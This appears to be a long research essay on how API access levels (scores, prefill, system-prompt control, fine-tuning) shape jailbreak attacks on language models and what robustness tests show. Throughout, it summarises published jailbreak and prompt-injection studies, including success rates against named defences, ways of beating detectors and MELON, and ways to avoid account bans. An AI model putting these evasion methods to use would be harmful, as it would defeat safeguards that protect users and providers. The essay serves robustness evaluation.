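OpenAI is close to leaving this market. On 6 January 2027, its remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. A customer who starts a job on the last possible day will have little more than a week to use the resulting model.

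OpenAI set an earlier date, 23 October 2026, for the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. These include the OpenAI models that Qi et al. and Pelrine et al. attacked, so other researchers can't repeat those experiments on OpenAI's service after that date.

The loss of o4-mini also ends customers' access to reinforcement fine-tuning, which gives them a different kind of control over the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a scoring rule they design. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training pushes it towards those with higher scores. To screen such a job properly, a provider has to consider what the grader rewards as well as what the data contains.

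Microsoft offers more models for fine-tuning, and its May 2026 list includes the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models. It limits fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to current customers, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). Microsoft also announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had become generally available, though only to customers it admits.

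Google sells fine-tuning through Vertex AI. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), an item from the news aggregator StreamingMeme, reports that in June Google's documentation offered tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. The "Pro" in the headline is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on 17 October, according to a customer's forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*. Labunets and colleagues used the separate fine-tuning interface in Google AI Studio, but a copy of Google's developer documentation hosted by Mintlify states that tuning now works only in Vertex AI.

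| Service | Models | Who can train, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 and four open-weight models (May 2026) | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers; GPT-5 by admission |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash (reported in June 2026) | Google Cloud customers |
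| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (July 2025) | Amazon's current terms may differ |

An attacker who can't get into any of these services can still fine-tune an open-weight model on rented computers without any screening. Access to a provider's service matters most when its model is much more capable than any the attacker could download. OpenAI now bars customers from fine-tuning its strongest models, but Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-5, so an evaluator can't assume that every strong OpenAI model is unavailable for fine-tuning.

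## Whether the levels form a single order

Levels of feedback can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but forms of control cannot, and most real attackers have a mixture of both. Evaluators therefore can't rely on testing a model against only the strongest attacker it is likely to face, because there may not be a single strongest one.

Access level B is at least as strong as level A if an attacker with B can run every attack that an attacker with A can, on the same target and with the same query budget. An attack here means the whole procedure, including how the attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies.

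Someone with access level B can usually imitate someone with level A by ignoring B's extra feedback and leaving its extra settings at their defaults. A single attack that works only with A is enough to show that B is not at least as strong as A. If each level allows an attack that the other does not, the two are incomparable. A ranking that can leave some pairs incomparable is called a partial order.

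A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 supports this approach for feedback. If someone can turn feedback B into feedback A by discarding detail or adding random noise, without knowing anything else about the target, then B is at least as useful as A for every decision, whatever the decision maker wants to achieve. Conversely, if B is at least as useful for every decision, such a conversion exists. For many pairs of information sources, neither can be converted into the other, because each is better for some decisions.

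### Comparing the levels in pairs

Text-only access, top-k scores and full log probabilities form a chain when attackers send the same kinds of input and differ only in feedback. An attacker who sees full log probabilities can delete all but the k highest and run any attack designed for top-k scores. An attacker who sees top-k scores can ignore them and use only the text. Neither step can be reversed within the same budget, because top-k scores omit the exact score of any token outside the top k, and a single text reply contains no scores.

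The levels form a single order only when the target is fixed. GPT-5.4 returns scores only with reasoning switched off, so an attack that uses scores targets a different configuration from the one that reasons before answering.

Prefill does not fit anywhere in this chain. It lets an attacker write an agreeable opening, whereas scores only let the attacker watch that opening's probability rise. But without scores, an attacker can't read any token's probability from a single reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues used whichever feature each provider offered. On GPT-4o, they used log probabilities to guide a search of up to 10,000 steps. Anthropic's models returned no scores, so the researchers used prefill on five of the six Claude models tested, which made a search unnecessary. On the sixth, Claude 3 Sonnet, they reused an attack from GPT-4 Turbo.

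The attacks reportedly succeeded on all 50 harmful requests for each of these models, although the judge wrongly counted several replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful. The success rates match, but neither attack could have run on the other company's models, because OpenAI offered no prefill on GPT-4o and Anthropic offered no scores.

System-prompt control and prefill are incomparable too, because each lets a caller put text where the other doesn't. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which catalogues jailbreak techniques, also treats the system prompt as a separate layer of the input. One service often gives developers both, but Claude Opus 4.6 accepts a system prompt and rejects prefill.

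Fine-tuning changes the weights, which no input can do, but it doesn't let the customer write the start of the original model's reply. A customer could train the model to begin its replies by agreeing, but the tuned model would be a different target, and the definition compares attacks on the same target.

In the table, each attacker can read text replies and has only the extra feature named in the first column.

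| Access | Stronger than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | – | – |
| Top-k scores | Text only | Prefill, system-prompt control, fine-tuning |
| Full log probabilities | Text only, top-k scores | Prefill, system-prompt control, fine-tuning |
| Prefill | Text only | Both kinds of score, system-prompt control, fine-tuning |
| System-prompt control | Text only | Both kinds of score, prefill, fine-tuning |
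| Fine-tuning, without loss figures | Text only | Both kinds of score, prefill, system-prompt control |
| All of these together | Each of them alone | – |

Someone who holds the weights can do all of this to the bare model. But if the provider's service adds a safety classifier, an attacker with only the weights can't test anything against that classifier.

Real attackers have combinations of access features. Suppose feedback has three levels and an attacker may or may not have each of three controls: the system prompt, prefill and fine-tuning. That gives 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations, and 276 pairs to compare. One combination is at least as strong as another if its feedback is at least as detailed and it includes all of the other's controls. This rule ranks 138 of the pairs, or half.

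### Hard cases

The rule treats features as independent, but some reveal more in combination. If a logit bias affects the top-k scores, an attacker can use the two together to recover the hidden scores. This gives the same information as full log probabilities but takes more queries. To measure the increase, let access B match access A at factor c if an attacker with B can run any attack that takes N queries with A in at most cN queries. For attacks that follow one hidden token, c is 2 (one query with the bias and one without), but for attacks that need the scores of a whole vocabulary, it is about 25,000, based on figures from Carlini and colleagues.

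The bias also has to be effective. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a change OpenAI made in March 2024 disabled two published attacks. But a list of the API's features would have been the same before and after that change.

Prefill with many samples is another case that is hard to place in a single order. Anyone who can sample replies can estimate the probability of a first token by counting, and prefill extends this to later positions. Suppose an attacker wants to know the probability of a particular ten-token reply, where each token has a 10 percent chance of following the ones before it. The whole reply has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so the attacker would need about 10 billion samples on average to see it once. With prefill, they can supply the reply's earlier tokens and sample only the next one, repeating this for each position. With 900 samples per position, or 9,000 in total, they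 could estimate the reply's log probability with a standard error of about 0.3.

Scores without prefill are of little help with such an unlikely reply, but for the first token they are far cheaper than sampling.

"Fine-tuning access" covers many levels because data filters differ in which changes to the model they permit. For the same model and training method, one service is at least as strong as another if it accepts every dataset and releases every tuned model that the other does. Two services are incomparable if their filters make different mistakes, so that each accepts data the other rejects. A provider can also weaken the access by tightening its filter without telling anyone or changing the documentation.

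Finally, for attacks that use first-token scores, unlimited queries that return only text are as good as 100 queries that return scores. The definition holds the budget fixed, but the idea of imitation still applies when budgets differ. The text-only attacker can sample enough to estimate every first-token probability as precisely as they like, and can also try any number of prompts.

With realistic budgets, neither attacker can imitate the other. A text-only attacker would need about 43 million samples to compare 100 prompts as finely as in the earlier example. With 10,000 queries they can't do that, but they can send 10,000 altered versions of a request, as Hughes and colleagues did. An attacker limited to 100 queries can't run that attack, even with scores.

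### What access permits and what known attacks achieve

Experiments measure how well particular attacks worked, and the results can seem to contradict the order. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks that tried to make an image classifier choose a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. The service returned only the top label and its score. Two attacks used the score: one by Ilyas and colleagues, and a new one that Suya and colleagues adapted from a strong attack designed for full scores. The new attack clearly overtook the older one as the number of queries grew, but the third attack, SignFlip, mostly did better than the new one even though it used only the label.

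This looks like a case in which less feedback is better. But anyone who sees the score can run SignFlip too. Let S(A) be the set of attacks that access A permits. If B is at least as strong as A, then S(B) contains everything in S(A), so

best success rate in S(B) ≥ best success rate in S(A)

The experiment compared individual attacks from the two sets and showed that researchers had not yet found a good use for the top score. A measured success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve at a given access level. Suya and colleagues therefore stress that researchers proposing an attack should also compare it with attacks that use only part of the available information.

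Scores probably help an attacker more than hard labels do. According to Suya and colleagues, the best hard-label attack succeeded 20 percent of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time. The best possible top-k attack must do at least as well as the best hard-label attack and no better than the best full-score attack, but nobody knows where in that range it falls.

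The attacker's skill can matter more than the level of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an online competition in which more than 500 participants attacked defences for language models. An automated search succeeded on 69 percent of a selected subset of tests. The participants collectively succeeded on all of them, even with limited information and feedback. More than 500 people have an advantage over one program, so the gap does not measure skill alone. But it shows that an automated search can miss attacks that would succeed at the same or a lower level of access.

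### Query costs and bans

Even attackers with identical feedback and control may not be able to spend the same number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied hard-label attacks on image classifiers of the kind that websites use to block forbidden pictures. A query that the classifier flags may cost the attacker an account, so they wrote the total cost as

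cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In every existing attack they measured, the classifier flagged about half of the queries or more. An attack called HopSkipJump, for example, took a median of 1,752 queries, including 953 flagged ones.

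They then designed a stealthier version of HopSkipJump, which made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that this trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs around 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Ranking the two versions by total queries therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by flagged queries.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) assumed that an account on the social network X can post 2,400 times a day and is suspended after 10 violations. If the filter flags half of the attacker's posts, the account lasts for about 20 posts. A stealthy attack may make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account at each daily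 limit, or more than a year if the attacker used only one.

Even the stealthy attacks may be too easy to detect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The attack that defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers with one bit of feedback per query ran on accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary customer with the same feedback and control might have lost access long before finishing.

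### Knowledge of the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless task, and MELON raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same action in both runs. When the attacker knew nothing about MELON, their automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time against a version of Llama 3.3. When the attacker knew MELON's full design and code, the search found attacks that worked only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

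Defences can also give an attacker feedback. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that screen text for injected instructions, using a search that received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision. The search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the detectors and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. A customer who learns only that a message was blocked would have less feedback to guide an attack, even if the model behind the detector returned full log probabilities.

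Developers may hope to keep such details private. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in computer security and assume that attackers know the design and have plenty of computing power. That is sensible for testing whether a defence is sound, but the results don't show how much effort an outsider would need.

### A related open model to practise on

Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who knows which public model a company started from and has that model's weights, but gets no feedback from the private version while preparing the attack. This attacker has less access to the target than someone who can chat with it.

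Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight public chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets each. In their attack, PGP, the attacker fine-tunes copies of the public model on other data, checks which successful attack prompts still work on the copies, and trains a simple classifier to recognize such prompts from the public model's internal values. The search then favours prompts of that kind. The table gives average success rates on 100 harmful requests for three of the eight model families.

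| Attack | What the attacker has | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Neither model | 17.4% | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| GCG | Public model's weights | 24.4% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| PGP | Public model's weights | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| GCG | Private model's weights | 47.4% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| AutoDAN | Private model's weights | 15.8% | 47.0% | 100.0% |

PGP did better than GCG on all eight families, even when GCG used the private model's own gradients. AutoDAN, which searches by making random changes to promising prompts, beat PGP on four of the eight when given the private weights. As with SignFlip, the order still holds because an attacker with both sets of weights could run PGP too. But a comparison of two levels of access has to give both attackers the same outside resources, including practice models.

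The attacker doesn't always need to identify the right public model. In most cases, PGP prompts worked best when the public and private models were from the same family, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60 percent. The researchers used small models that they fine-tuned themselves, so the rates may differ for commercial systems.

Surrogate models, which an attacker practices on, also reduce the number of queries needed when the attacker has access to the target. In an experiment on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues started the Square attack from images prepared on four surrogates. This cut its average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and its success rate was 100 percent both times. An earlier paper had reported that a different attack, which used surrogates and needed 1,242 queries, was better than Square, but Square needed fewer queries once it had surrogates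 too.

### For and against a numbered ladder

Researchers often rank access levels in a single order anyway. Park and colleagues divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Nasr and colleagues list three numbered settings: white-box access, black-box access with scores for every token, and black-box access with only the final output.

A ladder is easy to explain, and a policy can refer to a numbered level without listing every setting in an API. Nasr and colleagues' levels also form a single order if the attacker has the same control at the two black-box levels. Authors can make a longer ladder valid by having each level include everything below it. An evaluator could then start with text-only access and add scores, system-prompt control, prefill and fine-tuning in turn.

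Companies don't add features in that order. A ladder can include at most six of the 24 combinations above, and a service that offers any other combination has to be placed on a level that doesn't fit. For example, Claude models before Opus 4.6 offered prefill without scores. On the cumulative ladder just described, placing them below the scores level leaves out the prefill, and placing them at the prefill level implies that users also got scores, which Anthropic never provided.

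Papers also use the label "black-box" differently. Nasr and colleagues' "black-box" attackers may see the score of every token, but *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines black-box access as excluding those scores. Its main black-box attacker can't change the system prompt either. Nasr and colleagues allow "arbitrary inputs" at both of their black-box levels, but that phrase leaves unclear whether the attacker can write the system prompt or the start of the reply.

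A numbered scale is reasonable for feedback because each level includes the one below, but a list is more accurate for control. A description such as "top-20 scores, own system prompt, no prefill" is longer than "level 3", but it lets readers check whether another attacker had at least the same access.

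## What a robustness result at one level shows about another

Evaluators rarely test a model at every level of access, so readers have to infer from the level tested what would happen at the level they care about. If an attack succeeds at one level, readers can safely infer that it would also succeed at levels that give the attacker more access. Inferring from a failed attack that the model is robust is much riskier, even at the level tested.

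### The argument, premise by premise

For a fixed target and a fixed set of harmful requests, let S(A, q) be the highest success rate any attack can reach with access A and at most q queries per request. The argument has three premises.

1. If B is at least as strong as A, then S(A, q) ≤ S(B, q), because an attacker with B can run every attack that A permits.
2. A larger budget never lowers S, because the attacker can leave queries unused.
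3. If a test of one attack with access A and q queries measures a success rate m, then m ≤ S(A, q), because the best attack does at least as well as the one tested.

Together they give

m ≤ S(A, q) ≤ S(B, q)

Suppose an attack using only text succeeds on 60 percent of requests. A customer who also sees token scores, or who can prefill the reply, can run the same attack and so succeed on at least 60 percent. If the text-only attack succeeds on only 2 percent, that customer can succeed on at least 2 percent, but their success rate could be as high as 100 percent.

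| Measured rate with access A | S at level A | S at a stronger level | S at a weaker or incomparable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | At least 60% | At least 60% | No limit follows |
| 2% | At least 2% | At least 2% | No limit follows |

If a failed attack set an upper limit on success, that limit would also apply at weaker levels of access. If nobody with access B could ever exceed 2 percent, nobody with less access could either. This is the best reason to test with strong access. When a thorough search with scores, prefill and a free choice of system prompt finds nothing, that is evidence about many weaker attackers at once. It isn't proof, because the next attack might work. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust and can only show that a serious attempt failed to break it.

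*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) relies on part of this argument. It studies attacks that consist of a single user message and use only text feedback, on the grounds that techniques from this restrictive setting still apply in less restrictive ones. This holds for attacks but not for defences, since a filter or training method that stops every single-message attack may do nothing against an attacker who writes the start of the reply.

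A white-box test doesn't necessarily use the strongest access either. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives its white-box attackers the model's weights and gradients but rules out prefill and fine-tuning, to focus the evaluation on the model's own behaviour. Anyone who holds the weights can do both. A model that passed this test would have resisted attackers who can compute gradients but can't write the start of the reply or fine-tune the model, and few real attackers are limited in this way.

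### When the target or the measurement differs

The first premise applies to attackers on the same target, but two ways of reaching a model often differ in more than access. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 percent of requests in a chat app that has no safety classifier, while the company's API has a classifier that blocks nine in ten harmful replies. The same attack would succeed on about 6 percent of requests through the API, even though API customers have more feedback and control. The 60 percent result is evidence about the model without the classifier, which needs to be tested separately.

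For people who can't change the system prompt, that prompt is also part of the target. Park and colleagues varied only the system prompt. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of five personality prompts gave a higher attack success rate than the default prompt. In several combinations, the default prompt's rate fell outside the range of the other five. Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the prompts, so sending the requests alone would not have revealed these differences.

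Their most extreme case, in which the rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2 to 58 percent, shows how this can mislead a company. Suppose a company tests the model through an API with the default prompt, measures 2 percent, and then releases an assistant with the "conscientious" personality. The assistant's users have less access than the tester had, yet the same attack texts now work on 58 percent of requests. The rule still holds, because the tester could have written that system prompt too. S was therefore at least 58 percent at the tester's level, and the test underestimated it.

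Measurement errors affect the third premise. Many of these studies use only 50 requests. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, an attack that succeeds on all 50 could still have a true success rate as low as 94 percent on similar requests, and one that fails on all 50 could have a rate as high as 6 percent. These limits apply only to the tested attack, and S can be far higher.

Errors by the judge can distort the result more, because they can push a measured rate above S. A judge that mistakes a small share of refusals for harmful replies has little effect on a test with one try per request. With many tries, a single mistake is enough to count the request as a successful attack. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful reply will appear to fail on about 87 percent of requests after 100 tries, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰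 ≈ 0.87.

### Scores and prefill in the attacks of 2024

The attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the effect of access from everything else that changes between two tests, though they look like a demonstration of how much extra access helps an attacker. The researchers wrote a prompt that worked on many models and strengthened it with whatever each provider offered. GPT-4 judged the replies to 50 harmful requests. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are dated.

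| Target | First attack | Success rate | Second attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Written prompt | 28% | Prompt and score-guided search | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt rewritten for this model | 72% | The same, and score-guided search | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Attack text transferred from GPT-4 | 0% | Prompt and prefill | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | Attack text transferred from GPT-4 | 0% | Prompt and prefill | 100%, with judge errors |

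Unlike the first attack on GPT-4 Turbo, the second used log probabilities. It could also make far more queries, with up to 10,000 search steps and up to 10 restarts, and it could start from text that had already worked on an easier request. Some of the 68-point gain may therefore come from the extra queries or the better starting point. A text-only attacker with the same number of queries might have closed part of the gap.

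The starting point of a search alone can have a large effect. On Llama-2-7B, the written prompt alone succeeded on none of the requests, the prompt with a search succeeded on 50 percent, and the same search started from an earlier success succeeded on 100 percent. The attacker had identical access in both searches. Park and colleagues ran one of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2-7B in its default state, using requests from the same set, and measured a success rate of only 2 percent. The length of the search, its starting point or the system prompt could account for the difference. Someone who saw only the 2 percent result might have judged the model robust to attackers with access to scores.

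On GPT-4o, the general prompt failed on every request, and adding a search barely helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues then rewrote the prompt for this model and reached 72 percent before any automated search. They refined the new prompt by hand while watching the log probabilities on one example, and they placed part of it in the system message. The 72 percent therefore overstates what they had shown for a chat-app user, who has neither scores nor control of the system prompt, and the remaining 28 points do not capture everything that scores contributed.

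The results for Claude 2.1 depend on the judge. In a single attempt with prefill, the attack succeeded on 14 percent of requests according to GPT-4 and on 68 percent according to a rule that looked for refusal phrases. GPT-4's figure rose to 64 percent with 10 attempts and 100 percent with 100. But GPT-4 wrongly counted some replies as jailbreaks. In two of them, which the rule also counted, Claude 2.1 had copied the heading and numbered steps of the outline it was given without adding any content. The 100 percent is therefore not a dependable lower limit on S, though the rise from 0 percent may still be partly real.

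### A closer comparison, and a better design

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes much closer to isolating the effect of access. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same prompt to seven Claude models in three ways: entirely in the user message, split between the system and user messages, and split the same way with the opening of the model's reply prefilled. They tried each request once.

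| Model | User message only | System and user messages | System and user messages, with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0% | 70% | 82% |
| Claude 2.0 | 6% | 92% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 48% | 100% |

The second and third columns differ only in where the text goes. That change made a very large difference to Claude 2.0 but none to the three Claude 3 models, for which prefill made nearly all the difference. Neither system prompt access nor prefill was consistently more valuable across the family. An evaluator who concluded from Claude 2.0 that the system prompt mattered most, and tested only that on Claude 3 Opus, would have reported a success rate of zero.

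For Claude 3 Opus, extra attempts can't explain the gap. The transferred attack failed on every request even after 100 tries, while prefill succeeded on 76 percent of requests on the first try. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompt and prefill reinforced each other. The prompt alone succeeded on 48 percent of requests, prefill alone on 36 percent, and the two together on all of them.

A researcher could build on this experiment to measure the value of access more generally. An open-weight model makes the best target because the researcher can switch each feature on or off, whereas a commercial service offers only some combinations. The simplest version has four conditions: text only, text with scores, text with prefill, and text with both. All four use the same model version, system prompt, sampling settings, requests, judge, query budget and helper models (if the attacker uses any).

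Choosing the attacks is harder. Hiding the scores from a search that depends on them would severely weaken it and exaggerate how much scores matter. Each condition therefore needs attacks designed for it and tuned with similar effort. The conditions with more access also have to include the attacks from those with less. Otherwise, a weaker attack that uses scores could make having them look like a disadvantage, much as happened with top-k scores in image research.

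Finally, the test set has to be large enough. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 percent of 50 requests under one condition and 70 percent of the same requests under another, a difference of five requests. Even if those five were the only outcomes that changed, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. Fifty requests are plenty to detect the effect of prefill on Claude 3 Opus but too few to establish a ten-point difference. An experiment on an open-weight model would also leave out the provider's filters.

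### Equal access and equal budgets

Researchers comparing attacks often credit a new method with an improvement that comes from its extra access. For example, the Square attack on image classifiers looked worse than a newer attack until Suya and colleagues gave Square the same surrogate models the newer attack used.

Suya and colleagues also found that stopping every attack after the same number of steps, a common practice meant to make comparisons fair, can understate what an attack can do. One transfer attack's success rate rose from below 20 percent to nearly 80 percent when they let it run longer, and that still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off. An attacker preparing a transfer attack may not know when this has happened, because success on the surrogates reached 100 percent almost at once while success on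 the target was still climbing.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on language models, using 200 harmful requests and the same judge throughout. Every attack had text-only access and could make at most 100 calls to the target per request. The table shows results for five of the attacks on GPT-4o.

| Attack | Method | Success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Evolves prompts that people have written | 15.0% |
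| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to the request | 54.5% |
| PAIR | Revises prompts after reading the replies | 78.5% |
| TAP | Extends PAIR to a branching search | 85.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and places it in a scenario | 98.5% |

With equal access and budget, the measured success rate ranged from 15 to 98.5 percent depending on the attack. The range was even wider on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where Rainbow Teaming used all 100 calls on every request and never succeeded, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 97 percent of requests with about seven calls each. An evaluator could run Rainbow Teaming correctly, use 20,000 calls, and report that the model is perfectly robust to text-only attacks, even though ReNeLLM, which is also text-only, succeeds almost every time.

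In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used scores to reach a 100 percent attack success rate on GPT-4o, and ReNeLLM came close without them. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that an attacker needed scores to defeat GPT-4o. To show that extra access is necessary, a study would have to show that every attack with less access fails, not just that one with the extra access works.

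The ranking of attacks also depends on how many calls to the target are allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5 versus 43.5 percent), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 calls (96.0 versus 91.5 percent). He et al. therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against calls. They separately count calls to the attacker's own helper model, which can be numerous. ReNeLLM, for example, needs few calls to the target partly because it may rewrite a request many times before sending it.

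### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the developers of MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported 2 percent, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

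The new attacks didn't all have the same access. One family worked much as PAIR does, using the defended system's replies and actions, along with a score from a critic model. A second family used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model itself. The reward depended on perplexity, which is computed from the target's log probabilities for a chosen string, so these attacks needed token scores. The table gives the feedback used against each defence.

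| Defence | How it works | Feedback for the attack | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Replies and actions, graded by a critic | 99% on three models, 47% on GPT-5 Mini |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | The same | 95–100% on three models, 69% on GPT-5 Mini |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | The same | 96% |
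| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | The same, plus the detector's decision and confidence | 90–94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | The same as for the other detectors | 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Replies and actions, graded by a critic | 95% on Llama 3.3, knowing the defence |
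| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to block attacks | Token scores and a harm classifier's score; gradients in a second attack | 98%; 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | Token scores and a harm classifier's score | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Token scores | Every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret key | Token scores from both models | Bypassed in every case |

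The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. The attacks on the first three defences relied on replies and actions, so they would also work for any attacker with at least that feedback, including one who also has token scores. The attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel show what an attacker with scores can find, but not that an attacker with text-only access could have found the same texts. Such an attacker could still use those texts once someone else had found them.

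The results for GPT-5 Mini cast the most doubt on the defences' earlier results. A fixed attack from a public benchmark succeeded 0 percent of the time against this model in all eight set-ups, seven with a defence and one without. The adaptive search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded between 47 and 81 percent of the time. It succeeded 75 percent of the time against the undefended model, so the fixed attack was too weak to show whether a defence helped. The search had a better method, more feedback and more tries than the fixed attack, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

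Human attackers in the same study also succeeded, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to unusual access. They submitted texts one at a time, saw the system's reasoning and actions, and learned whether they had succeeded, but weren't told which defences were in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. However, seeing the system's reasoning gave them more feedback than most outsiders get.

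### Do tests with strong access exaggerate the risk?

A developer might object that few real attackers have token scores, 800 free attempts or a copy of the paper that describes the defence. On queries, He and colleagues similarly argue that a test with unlimited calls misrepresents real attackers, who face rate limits and account suspensions. Suya and colleagues add, citing research on real attacks, that attackers tend to prefer cheap, easily automated methods.

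Data from Nasr and colleagues' own competition give the objection some support. On one pair of tasks, 11.1 percent of the texts people submitted worked against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, compared with 0.4 percent when MELON protected it. The best attackers got past MELON, but on this model it stopped most of what ordinary participants tried. But submissions worked slightly more often against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting with MELON than without it, and on several models they worked more often with PromptGuard than without it. Participants chose what to attempt, so differences in skill and effort could explain any of these gaps.

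Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. But they argue that a defence should not be called secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary machines can break it in a day. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

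How much access a test should give the attacker depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A company that wants to estimate how often its users will obtain harmful replies should test with its users' access, budgets and risk of suspension. It would learn little about that frequency from the high success rate of an attacker with access to gradients. If the company instead claims that its model resists attacks, weak tests are the greater danger, because they can produce a success rate of zero even when the claim is false.

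Limits on access also protect models less than the objection implies. He et al. combined several techniques that need few resources into an attack that succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, using only text. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the exact rate is open to doubt, but almost any customer can make 20 calls. Attackers also share what they find, so a test limited to what chat-app users could discover on their own would miss attack prompts published by someone with access to scores or gradients.

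### Why a result needs a date

The access that API customers have depends on what the provider offers at the time. In December 2023, OpenAI began offering the log probabilities that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. A robustness test that used only text feedback would have matched customers' access in November but not a month later, even if the model's weights hadn't changed. Its result would still be correct for the earlier service, but it wouldn't show that the model could resist attacks from customers with the new access.

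When a provider removes a feature, earlier attack successes go out of date. OpenAI's change to the logit bias in 2024 stopped two published attacks from running, so their success rates no longer described what a new attacker could do directly. But the change did not itself disable the texts those attacks had already produced. To find out what the removal achieved, a provider has to resend those texts under the new conditions and also consider texts found on other services. For example, the attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues carried over from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Sonnet, sent as an ordinary user message, succeeded on 86 percent of requests at the first attempt.

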